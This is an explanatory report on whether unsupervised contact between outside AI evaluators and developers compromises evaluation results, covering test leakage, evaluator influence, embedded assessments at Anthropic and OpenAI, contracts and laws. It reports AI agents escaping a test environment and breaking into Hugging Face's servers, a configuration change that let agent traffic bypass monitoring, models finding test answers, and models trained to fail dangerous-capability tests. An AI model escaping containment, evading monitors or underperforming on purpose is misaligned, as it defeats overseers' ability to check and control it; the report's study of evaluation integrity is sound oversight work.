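# Unsupervised contact between AI evaluators and developers, and whether it compromises evaluation results

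## How can contact between evaluators and developers compromise a result?

Companies that build advanced AI systems (developers) increasingly let outside people or organisations (evaluators) test their models or examine their safety practices, often before a model's release. Governments run some evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Others are independent research organisations, such as METR and SecureBio, which tests models for biosecurity risks. Evaluators' results matter because a developer has an obvious interest in the outcome of its own tests. Even the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists independence of method as one reason to use outside assessors.

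That independence has limits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Evaluators also often need the developer's staff to explain what they are looking at. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a new arrangement with much closer contact, the embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the tools that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Someone who works in a company's offices for weeks will probably sometimes talk to people and use systems unsupervised. Whether readers can still rely on the evaluator's report depends on what that contact could have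 changed.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluator might test whether a new model can help an amateur troubleshoot dangerous laboratory work by asking it 200 secret questions. Two guides describe how the evaluator would do this: UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from before February 2025, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union.

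In the design stage, the evaluator defines what it wants to measure, settles the questions and scoring rules, and collects human or model scores for comparison. UK AISI does this, and drafts the report, before it starts working with the model, so that it can run the tests immediately when time is short and still check their quality. Settling the plan early also leaves less room for later conversations with the developer to change the test. But developers may still be involved in the design, by paying for the questions, helping to write them, or arguing about which risks the test should cover.

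The next step is elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and tuning to bring out a model's full ability. NAAIMES recommends splitting the questions into three groups, with a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator should not look at the last group while tuning. Evaluators and developers probably have the most contact during this step, which is also the part of the test that the evaluator has fixed least in advance. UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who know the model best, covering elicitation techniques, safeguards and the company's own test results. It also leaves the final prompts and settings out of its advance plan, because nobody can choose them before seeing the model.

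When the evaluator runs the test, its questions usually go to the developer's servers, even if the two sides never speak. For this reason, UK AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and to investigate large gaps. This is a sensible way to catch a broken set-up, but evaluators may not re-examine results that agree with the developer's, so errors in the developer's favour are more likely to go unnoticed.

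Human experts or a second language model then score the answers against the rules. Contact can influence this step if the developer sees the rules or disputes individual marks. The developer also commonly reads the report before it is published. Contact at this stage can't change what the model did in the test, but it can change what readers learn about it. OpenAI supports assessors in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information in its drafts but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

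### Test leakage

Contact compromises a result most simply when test questions, answers or scoring rules reach the developer or the model before or during the test. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When OpenAI presented its o3 model, it reported a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that its contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3.

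According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and can see both the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set (test items that the evaluator keeps from the developer). Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called that set "unseen-by-OpenAI", but the clarification describes it as 50 problems, still in preparation, whose statements OpenAI would receive without the solutions. Besiroglu's statement under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the rest of the material for training, which outsiders cannot check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in a copy from November 2026, still lists OpenAI as having exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark.

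A leak raises the score on a mathematics benchmark, but it could lower the score on a test of dangerous abilities, where the developer may prefer a low result. The developer could train the model to refuse or fail the leaked questions while the model kept the ability everywhere else. SecureBio reports only summary statistics to developers, so that they cannot identify particular tasks and optimise for them.

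### Evaluator influence

Contact with a developer can also change what evaluators test, how they score or what they report, an effect called evaluator influence. Because developers take part voluntarily, an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has to stay on good terms with its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the resulting implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could put future access at risk. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who grow close to a developer's staff may soften what they write.

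Contact can compromise a result even when nobody asks for a favour. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team knows about a weak monitor and will replace it next month. The evaluator is short of time and tests something else, so the weak monitor never appears in the report. She told the truth and his choice was defensible, but the report gives readers a more favourable picture than it would have if the two hadn't talked. This kind of influence is hard for outsiders to detect because the report contains no false statement. There is little evidence on how strongly it affects AI evaluators, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research, building on studies of auditors, into how bias, conflicts of interest and working conditions affect their judgments.

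### Changes to the model, the test environment or the logs

Using a developer's systems also counts as contact, and anyone with access to the model, the test environment or the records can change them. A developer may do so by accident. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a degraded model because of numerical compression, software bugs or configuration changes, and that average scores alone may not reveal the problem. A developer could also do this deliberately by substituting a weaker or more cautious version during the test. In either case, the evaluator reports accurately on a different model from the one the public will use.

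Evaluators' test setups can also cause problems. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries because of the partners' testing configurations and controls, combined with the abilities of recent models. The disclosure concerned security rather than false scores, but a model that can get out of its test environment may also be able to look up the answers, a form of cheating that NAAIMES tells evaluators to watch for.

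An embedded evaluator can reach more of a developer's systems, where small changes can have large effects. During its work at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single software setting made the company's systems mislabel an AI agent's traffic, so the traffic bypassed monitoring entirely. An evaluator who forgot to restore such a setting would leave a gap in the records that others need to check the assessment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) accept in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper model access creates more opportunities for tampering unless the developer adds safeguards.

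### Actual compromise and the appearance of it

A result is compromised when contact has changed it enough to alter the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a model can really solve 30% of a set of problems, but its developer has trained it on a leaked fifth of them, solutions included. It gets that fifth right and 30% of the rest, for a score of 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44%. If a rival model scores 40%, the leak has reversed the ranking and the result is compromised. If the rival scores only 20%, the published score is still wrong, but the ranking is unchanged, so the result is not compromised in this sense.

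The definition should cover only changes that move a result away from what a sound test of the same model would have shown. A developer's tip that fixes a botched set-up also changes the conclusion, but few people would call the corrected result compromised.

The appearance of compromise can do harm even without evidence that a result was compromised. Epoch AI's disclosures about FrontierMath showed that OpenAI had the opportunity to influence its score, since it had the problems, a reason to want a high score, and a contract that kept its role quiet. Nothing in Epoch AI's clarification shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But readers still had to take the score partly on trust, which an outside benchmark is meant to prevent. UK AISI says that outside evaluation should remove "real or perceived conflicts or biases". A result can also be badly wrong without any contact. In June 2026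 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems.

Whether a leak was accidental or deliberate matters a great deal for blame and contracts, but a leaked test question inflates the score just as much either way. Someone who leaks a file by accident has no reason to delete the email, while someone who leaks it deliberately may well delete it. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence against a deliberate leak than against an accidental one. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and claims that its procedures would withstand harmful misuse even by a company that broke the contract.

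### Unsupervised by whom?

Strictly, unsupervised contact is communication with developer staff, or use of developer systems, that no third person observes and no reliable record captures. People often use "unsupervised" more loosely, so it helps to ask which observer is absent.

The person supervising an evaluator's contact with a developer may be an escort who works for the developer. Charnock and colleagues discuss escorts, supervised workspaces and activity logs mainly as ways to protect a company's secrets. An escort with that job is poorly placed to notice an evaluator becoming lenient, and has little reason to object. The escort's presence may even keep the evaluator from learning things, because employees may tell a visitor more in an informal conversation than through documented channels, including worries they have not raised with management.

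The evaluator's own organisation may also be absent from these contacts. If only one person is on site, colleagues at home know only what that person brings back, and they may learn even less if rules forbid offsite copies or the developer's lawyers review the notes. There may also be no observer independent of both sides.

Suppose an evaluator interviews an engineer in private, and a recording goes straight to the evaluator's colleagues. The developer would be right to call the interview unsupervised from its side, but the evaluator's organisation can review everything that was said.

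| Contact | Developer | Evaluator's organisation | Neutral observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private interview, recording sent to the evaluator's colleagues | Absent | Has the recording | Absent |
| Interview with a company escort, no recording | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Work on a company laptop that logs activity | Holds the log | Sees the log only if the developer shares it | Absent |
| Conversation over lunch | Absent | Absent | Absent |

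Only the lunch is clearly unsupervised in the strict sense. The laptop is a doubtful case, because a log is reliable only if the party that holds it cannot edit it without being detected.

### When contact is a hazard and when it is the evidence

Contact is mostly a danger for the 200 secret questions, because the test depends on the model not having seen them. Nearly every protection involves telling the developer less. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself, withholds solutions and scoring information for the other private ones, and compares the model's performance on the two groups. An evaluator could, in principle, run much of such a test without meeting anyone from the company. But elicitation would be weaker, since staff who know the model can explain how to get the best out of it, and weaker elicitation can also produce a bad result by underrating a dangerous model.

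An embedded evaluator who had no contact with the developer would have almost nothing to report. Charnock and colleagues name three sources of evidence (infrastructure, staff and documents), and an evaluator reaches all of them through the developer. METR described one flaw it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. When METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had to ask how the company had assembled the data they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. Avoiding contact would have protected the investigators from influence, but they would have had worse data.

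In an embedded assessment, evaluators still have reason to keep their plan secret, even though there may be no answer key to protect. A developer that knows which system they will examine next, and when, has time to tidy the documents and brief the staff. An evaluator may therefore want to talk openly and at length with engineers about how a monitor works without revealing when it will test that monitor.

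### Presumption and burden of proof

Often nobody can establish what passed between an evaluator and a developer. One legal tool for deciding under that kind of uncertainty is a presumption, a rule that treats something as true before anyone has proved it. A rebuttable presumption gives way once the other side produces enough evidence against it, while a conclusive one holds whatever the evidence. AI law already contains a presumption that favours developers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a company that signs and complies with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gains a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

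Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce evidence and persuade, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose Epoch AI tests o3 on 50 held-out problems and the result is ambiguous. This could easily happen, since at a true score of 25% chance alone gives a standard error of about six percentage points. OpenAI's score then stands if the sceptics bear the burden, but readers should set it aside if OpenAI does. A rebuttable presumption of compromise would put the burden on OpenAI, which could meet it with a clear enough result on the held-out problems. Under a conclusive presumption, readers would reject the score even if the two results matched exactly.

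## What contact do evaluators have with AI developers today, and what do the rules say about it?

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked remotely. Charnock and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as testing versions of a model through an API, which lets one computer program send requests to another. In 2026 evaluators began working in developers' offices, first for days or weeks and then for months. The law hardly addresses this change. Legislators in Europe and the United States want evaluators to be independent, but none of the provisions discussed below presumes that a result is compromised because an evaluator spent time with the developer's staff. For now, most of the rules on contact are in private contracts between evaluators and developers.

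### Contact at a distance

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). Evaluators could publish research only after OpenAI had reviewed it and approved it in writing. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential, so an evaluator needed OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI reviewed research for confidentiality and accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy is more delicate, because a developer and an evaluator can disagree about the facts.

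OpenAI also influences how evaluators run their tests. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company says it gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding tool. This is reasonable because a stripped-down set-up can make a model look weaker than it is. But it also means the developer helps choose the method of a test that is supposed to check it, and this can happen without anyone visiting an office.

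### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

METR's three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026 involved only one person, who found vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring.

The second visit followed a security incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

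Charnock and colleagues report that the three investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

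Investigators who can't query a company's database themselves depend heavily on its staff. They can't check what an engineer says about the data, so they have to believe the engineer or ask for another extract, which the company will again prepare. Limits on access to systems can therefore make conversations with staff more important, even though a developer may impose those limits partly to reduce its contact with outsiders.

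### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

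On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The employee's managers would not attend a private interview, so a recording would be the only check on it. Reuters does not mention recordings in its short account of the proposal.

Anthropic announced its own arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

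Anthropic also asks its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. (Alignment is the question of whether a model does what its developers intend.) Six people with desks in the building could easily have hundreds of conversations in a month. Nobody could realistically sit in on them all, and if someone did, employees would no longer be talking to METR as they talk to colleagues.

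Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which it defines as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet both conditions and still have regular informal contact with the company's engineers, such as having lunch with the same ones every day.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. METR has the highest level of access, with publication rights similar to those at the middle level and employee-like access. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.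 Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review, so SecureBio could gain from pleasing the company whose work it is judging. This incentive may not influence SecureBio, but it is the same one that worries people about voluntary access in general.

According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. An early example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, which seems much broader than what Reuters describes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so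 to protect information that could help other AI developers.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is ambiguous, months of conversation with staff who favour one interpretation could sway an evaluator towards it, a risk that is much smaller when the evidence can be read only one way. Readers would need to see the evidence to check whether this had happened, and most of it is missing from the public version.

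### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on information. Its first statement, given to the Wall Street Journal and quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI's research leaders published a longer note on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an internal investigation had found a more serious breach of trust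 than the three had described publicly, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They did not say what the information was.

Korbak gives a different account in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

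Balesni also linked his dismissal to contact with outsiders. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote in their open letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang concluded that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

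The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can have the job of talking to an evaluator and still tell it something that company policy forbids. Outsiders can't find out whether this happened because neither side has published a record of the conversations. A record held by someone both sides trusted could have shown a breach if there was one, or cleared the employees if there wasn't. The employees might have needed that record more than the report's readers did, although discussion of unsupervised contact tends to treat records as a protection for readers.

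Whichever account is right, the dismissals could also affect later evaluations. The three researchers warned that their firing was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Employees who know something unwelcome about a safety system now have more reason to be careful with evaluators than those with good news. Evaluators may therefore hear a more favourable selection of facts, even if nobody at the company planned it. OpenAI has replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

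### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit lab that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models as they work.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
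|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems, approved researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, monitoring records |
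| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents, researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, they will spend about 500 person-days there, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce will stay for six weeks from early December and hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment. METR's work covers one training run for now, and a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

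Apollo's researchers will spend far more time at OpenAI than earlier evaluators did. Apollo can suggest employees for them to talk to, but OpenAI makes the selection, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators approached by any other employee must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. It also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

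Her count fits the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce access to researchers who can provide context, but lists only models and records for METR. METR may therefore work under almost opposite conditions at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which encourages its employees to speak to METR's team as colleagues. A difference between METR's reports on the two companies could come from what METR heard as well as from what the companies did.

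The list of approved employees controls who may talk to Apollo, but an approved engineer could still spend an hour alone with an evaluator, unrecorded, which would be unsupervised contact in the strict sense. The list protects OpenAI's information more than it protects the evaluator's judgment. It also lets OpenAI, the company under assessment, choose whom the evaluator talks to, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it chose them for their expertise, their discretion or their enthusiasm.

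Critics have mostly complained that the evaluators have too little access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what outsiders could examine. thezvi noted that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

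Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, so at least one body besides OpenAI's management and Transluce can compare them with the public report.

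Goodfire's role is harder to classify as outside evaluation. OpenAI says the work is primarily for its own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. According to the newsletter thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The newsletter concludes that the arrangement resembles contract work. Close contact is normal and useful in contract work, but the published findings shouldn't carry the weight of an independent assessment.

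### Apollo's attestation term

Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation (a signed statement that a fact is true) or Apollo establishes the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for two weeks during a training run. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this formally, and publish it if the company agrees. It can also look for the gap in the monitoring logs, if it has access to them, and publish what it finds. If neither works, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to formally confirm something an employee had said. Readers would learn that there was a disagreement, but probably not that it was about a monitor.

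The term is clearly useful because engineers misremember things and pass on rumours, and an evaluator who publishes an unchecked remark can mislead readers as badly as one who leaves it out. Of all the arrangements made in 2026, this comes closest to a rebuttable presumption about contact, because a statement made in conversation is given no weight in public until someone confirms it. But it applies only to individual statements, and nobody has to show that Apollo's overall result is free of influence.

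It will also probably work unevenly. OpenAI has much more reason to confirm an employee's remark that the monitor was never switched off than a remark that it was. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over incidents including the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made it more reluctant to sign a statement that one of its safety systems failed. Apollo can avoid this problem only where it can establish the fact for itself, and it depends on OpenAI for access to the necessary records. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

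The term restricts what Apollo publishes, but its staff can still be influenced by what they know. An evaluator who hears about the monitor will probably look harder at that training run, and one who hears a convincing explanation for an odd result may stop investigating it. Both effects would affect the final report even if it didn't quote any employees.

Apollo won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that evaluators lacked under OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Because of it, outsiders can at least discuss the attestation term.

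### What the laws and codes require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, covers outside evaluators in Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). This requirement restricts who may do the work but contains no presumption about results obtained after contact with the developer. It also leaves open whether an evaluator who was independent on the first day still is after four months in the developer's office. Under Article 53(4) of the Act, companies can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only those that comply with European harmonised standards receive a presumption of conformity. *Frontier AI Auditing* incorrectly describes the code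 as giving developers that presumption.

Illinois has gone further than most American states. Under SB 315, large developers must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Starting in 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, they must also hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance. The provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote do not presume that unsupervised contact compromises an evaluation. They also let the developer choose and hire its own auditor, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

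SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, lets an organisation apply to a state agency for official designation as an independent verification organisation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers don't have to use one. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. *Key Institutional Considerations* mentions no presumption for or against an evaluator's results in either law, but its summaries are short and may have left one out, so confirming this would require reading the statutes.

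Other legislatures have taken up similar measures. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five verification organisations, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether such organisations would be useful. A bill in Ohio would license organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require licensed organisations to assess large developers every six months. As summarised, all of these measures deal with evaluators' qualifications or developers' duty to hire them. A licensing agency might look at evaluators' funding and shareholdings, but it would need a separate rule to find out whom they had talked to during an assessment.

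In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and it presents the November agreements as a way of keeping that commitment. Neither company mentions a presumption or any limit on contact. Anthropic's employee-like access and OpenAI's approved lists could both satisfy such a general promise.

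### Technical standards and the problem of invalid results

Evaluators and developers have written their own standards, which focus more on what can make a result invalid. Under OpenAI's playbook, evaluators should check for several problems, including refusals, faulty questions and contamination. It defines contamination as overperformance because test material appeared in the model's training data or because the model could find it during the test. This definition applies however the material got there, so it would cover questions that an evaluator leaked to an engineer if they ended up in training, but not an engineer persuading an evaluator to drop a question. The playbook calls for details of the claim, the model, the budget and the set-up, but not for an account of conversations between the evaluator and the developer.

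The guide by NAAIMES, the international measurement network, also doesn't presume that contact compromises an evaluation. It advises evaluators to keep some questions for the final score and to investigate large gaps between their results and the developer's published ones, which would catch some kinds of leakage. But a suspicious score triggers the investigation, regardless of what contact took place.

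The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum operating conditions in a standard called AEF-1. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so that readers can see what it could and couldn't do and decide how far to trust the results. Used this way, the standard only requires disclosure. If Transluce reports that OpenAI refused it access to something, neither readers nor OpenAI have to presume that the findings are unsound.

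*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a stricter rule about when a finding stops being valid. A finding should apply only to the version of the system that the evaluator tested and to the uses and conditions set out in its record. If the developer updates the model, it must be assessed again. The paper also proposes that evaluators record what they excluded from the review and how this limits their conclusions. The rule would apply without proof that the update had changed the result, which makes it a useful precedent for a similar rule about contact. Contact is harder to handle, though, because informal conversations usually aren't dated and labelled the way new model versions are.

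Without such a rule, disputes follow the process set out in the contract. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a limit on access, it starts with its contact at OpenAI and can then go to the company's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the foundation's board. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators should eventually be able to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

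## How much does contact change results?

The contracts and laws that govern contact are based largely on guesses about how much harm it does. No study appears to have measured how unsupervised contact affects an AI evaluation. A direct test would need two groups of evaluators to assess the same model, with only one group free to talk to the developer's staff, and an independent way to tell which group's results were more accurate. The embedded assessments of 2026 are too few and too varied for such a comparison.

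Evidence on how much contact changes evaluation results has to come from similar cases. AI researchers have measured how much a model's score rises when its developer trains it on test material. Medical researchers have compared assessors who know which patients received a treatment with assessors who don't. In India, economists changed the terms on which auditors work for polluting factories. METR has described how its relations with developers shaped one of its reports. The measured effects range from none to more than a doubling of a score, so the effect to expect depends greatly on which of these cases an evaluation resembles.

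### Training on test material

The largest measured effect in AI comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which studied Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types in a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts millions of votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

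Developers can collect the questions and votes from contests that involve their own models, so they get more data when their models appear more often. On some days the site chose models from OpenAI or Google up to 34% of the time, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while the developers of 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

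To measure how much training on Arena data helps, researchers trained versions of a model with different proportions of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%.

This experiment measures the value of having many similar questions, not the test itself. A developer with the exact questions and answers could presumably gain at least as much. An engineer who chats with an evaluator will come away with a few hints at most, but a developer can use a hint to create much more material. If the evaluator mentions that the test is mostly about troubleshooting failed cell cultures, the developer can write thousands of questions about cell cultures without seeing the real ones.

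Some of the gain may also be real, since practice on questions from actual users could make a model more useful to them. Singh and colleagues suspect, however, that developers are mostly fitting their models to the tastes of the site's visitors. The experiment also provides no evidence about tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer might use the same material to lower its model's score.

### Choosing which scores to publish

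Chatbot Arena also had an unannounced policy of letting a few developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in one month before it released its Llama 4 models.

A developer can raise its published score without improving its model by submitting several versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose it submits 27 identical copies of one model. Their scores will differ by chance because each copy gets different questions and voters. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high, or ten points if the standard error is five. Real versions differ in quality, so the winner's lead usually reflects some real advantage, but readers can't tell how much of it is luck. Singh and colleagues confirmed that this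 kind of selection raises scores, using simulations and private versions they submitted themselves.

The advantage came from an arrangement between the evaluator and some developers that readers didn't know about, and it did not require anyone to leak a secret. Singh and colleagues learned of the arrangement from the site's organisers, whom they had contacted in November 2024 to ask why one of their own models appeared so rarely. They did not observe the organisers' dealings with other companies, but they think some of the site's problems may have developed gradually, as the organisers made one concession after another to large developers. If so, a recording of any single conversation might have shown nothing improper.

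Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and would benefit from the changes they recommend. They disclose this. Part of their data is public, so others can check many of their counts, but their account of how the problems arose is harder to verify.

Leaderboard organisers deal with dozens of competing developers, some of whom will complain if a rival gets favours. Complaints from one of these developers led to this study. In an embedded assessment, an evaluator works alone with one developer, and no competitors are watching.

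### What the FrontierMath dispute established

Outsiders learned a good deal about OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems from the January 2025 disclosures, but almost nothing about whether that access had raised o3's score of just over 25%.

OpenAI's access to the problems could have accounted for anywhere from none to nearly all of o3's 25% score. If o3 was really no better than its predecessors and could solve only 2% of the problems, it would have needed to learn the answers to about another 23% in advance. OpenAI had most of the solutions, so this was possible, but its access is equally consistent with OpenAI having kept its verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

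Epoch AI's held-out set, still unfinished at the time, can help distinguish these possibilities. If o3 did much better on the problems OpenAI could study than on the held-out ones, leakage would be the obvious explanation.

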